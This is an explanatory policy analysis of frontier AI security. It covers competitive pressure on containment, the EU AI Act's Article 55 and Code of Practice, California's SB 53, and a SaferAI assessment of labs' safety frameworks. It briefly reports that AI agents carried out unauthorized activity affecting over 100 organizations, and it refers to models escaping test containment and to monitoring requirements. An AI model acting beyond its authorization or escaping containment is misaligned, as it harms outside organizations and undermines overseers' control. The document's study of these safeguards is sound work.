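On November 2, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", this time with Cathedral, the startup that had broken into Anthropic's business systems.

### Whether competition rewards speed

A company that delays a model loses time to its rivals, while much of the benefit of safer testing goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Those organizations had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containment.

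According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, more security could slow AI development and complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings. Some OpenAI staff who warned about security thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

However, competition weakens some kinds of security more than others. A company has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights but less reason to contain its tests, because the harm from an escape falls mainly on others. Anthropic's spring effort fits this pattern: it reduced access to systems holding weights but missed outside evaluations. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic may simply have overlooked the tests.

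OpenAI responds to the charge by saying that its recent actions show its security program is working. Anthropic says a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but preventing a race across the industry requires companies and governments to coordinate. It says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

The pauses are evidence that both companies will give up weeks of work for security. Anthropic's April effort is stronger evidence than the pauses after July, because it began before any public embarrassment. But most of the known pauses were short, and neither company has shown it would accept a delay long enough for it to lose its place in the market. The critics are therefore more persuasive about projects that take years, such as SL5 facilities, than about software fixes that take weeks.

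### What the law demands

A law can require a result, a particular technique or a published policy. The main rules for AI companies differ in which of these they choose:

| Rule | Legal force | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Binding | A result: adequate cybersecurity |
| Security part of the EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | A goal the company sets, plus listed measures or a justified alternative |
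| California's SB 53 | Binding | A published policy that the company follows |
| US agencies' practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Recommended techniques |

#### The EU AI Act and its code

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission says this threshold is under review. The Act covers any company that places such models on the EU market, wherever it is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

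The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the duty as ensuring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". That wording leaves companies free to choose their methods. It doesn't specify which attackers companies must defend against or what chance of theft is acceptable, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether protection against criminals alone is adequate.

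The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but has to prove its compliance some other way.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. The security part of the report has to:

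1. state the company's security goal
2. describe every security measure it has adopted
3. explain how the measures meet the goal and how far they follow standards or guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study
4. justify any departure from the measures listed in the Code

The listed measures include engineering and procedural controls, such as sandboxes, background checks and insider-threat training, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company may replace a listed measure if it can show that the alternative achieves the same objective. This flexibility is useful because a fixed list would soon go out of date, but the AI Office needs enough expertise to judge the alternatives. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to pay for such expertise, and that relying on industry to help write the standards could weaken them.

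The report is due when a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the report would probably never have been due. Gardhouse and colleagues identify a related weakness in the Act, which assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use.

Other parts of the Code apply earlier. Companies must track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed. For a model already on the market, a near miss can also require an updated report if it undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. These duties could force a company to explain a containment failure to the regulator, but only after the failure or near miss has happened.

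According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can begin enforcing the rules for new models in 2026 and for existing ones in 2027. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate obligations for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

#### SB 53 and the October practices

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. Unlike the EU's model report, the framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

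A single fine would be small for these companies, about 1.3 percent of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. The law may also encourage vague promises, because a company that promises to check every sandbox before every test violates its framework the first time it misses one. If it promises only "appropriate" checks, it can argue that it complied. Publishing the promises still helps, because journalists, customers and staff can compare them with what the company does.

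The practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 deal more directly with test environments and recommend specific steps, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

### How specific the companies' frameworks are

SB 53 ties its penalties to a company's own framework, so its force depends on what the company promises in it. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the researchers' reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

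Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. That is higher than any company's actual score because different companies did best on different criteria.

#### Vague thresholds

The assessment uses "containment" to mean security that keeps a thief from taking a model's weights and the model from copying itself out. It recommends pairing a capability threshold with a containment threshold. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a criminal group with $1 million will have less than a 5 percent chance of stealing it. If the company couldn't meet the containment threshold, it would stop developing or releasing the model until it could.

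The actual frameworks were much less definite. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most used loose language, such as "may consider", about major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

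Anthropic's framework at least describes the attackers it is meant to guard against. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about when safeguards are needed than about what they must achieve. A model with High capability needs them before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that two honest inspectors could easily apply differently.

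The companies' operating rules are easier to check. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. It already required monitoring during training and tests, and it then extended that requirement to any use of Astra with tools. An inspector with access to the logs could look for unmonitored runs. Anthropic instructs testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation, which an inspector could also check if the testers keep records.

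#### Who can overrule a product team

The frameworks were also weak on assigning responsibility for risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent for documenting an executive risk officer, and only three other companies, G42, Cohere and Microsoft, received any credit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored zero. The frameworks were often unclear about who could make or veto a final decision.

The EU Code is more precise about responsibility. A company can satisfy its rules partly by giving a senior executive the job of monitoring risk, as long as that executive doesn't also run research or product development. This would help when a product deadline conflicts with a security pause. Since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, they have to adopt this arrangement or meet the requirement in another way.

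#### What the scores leave out

The assessment checked whether each commitment appeared in a company's documents. It did not measure the quality of the commitments or the company's actual security. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a better framework without changing its defenses, and a company with strong defenses could score badly because it keeps the details secret. The scoring also involves judgment, but readers can check it against the published quotations.

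The scores also predate the incidents of 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, starting with sandboxes for models still in development.

A revision can also weaken a framework. The December assessment found that some companies had loosened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. The EU Code requires each updated model report to include a list of changes and the reasons for them. The AI Office receives that list, but the company doesn't have to publish it.
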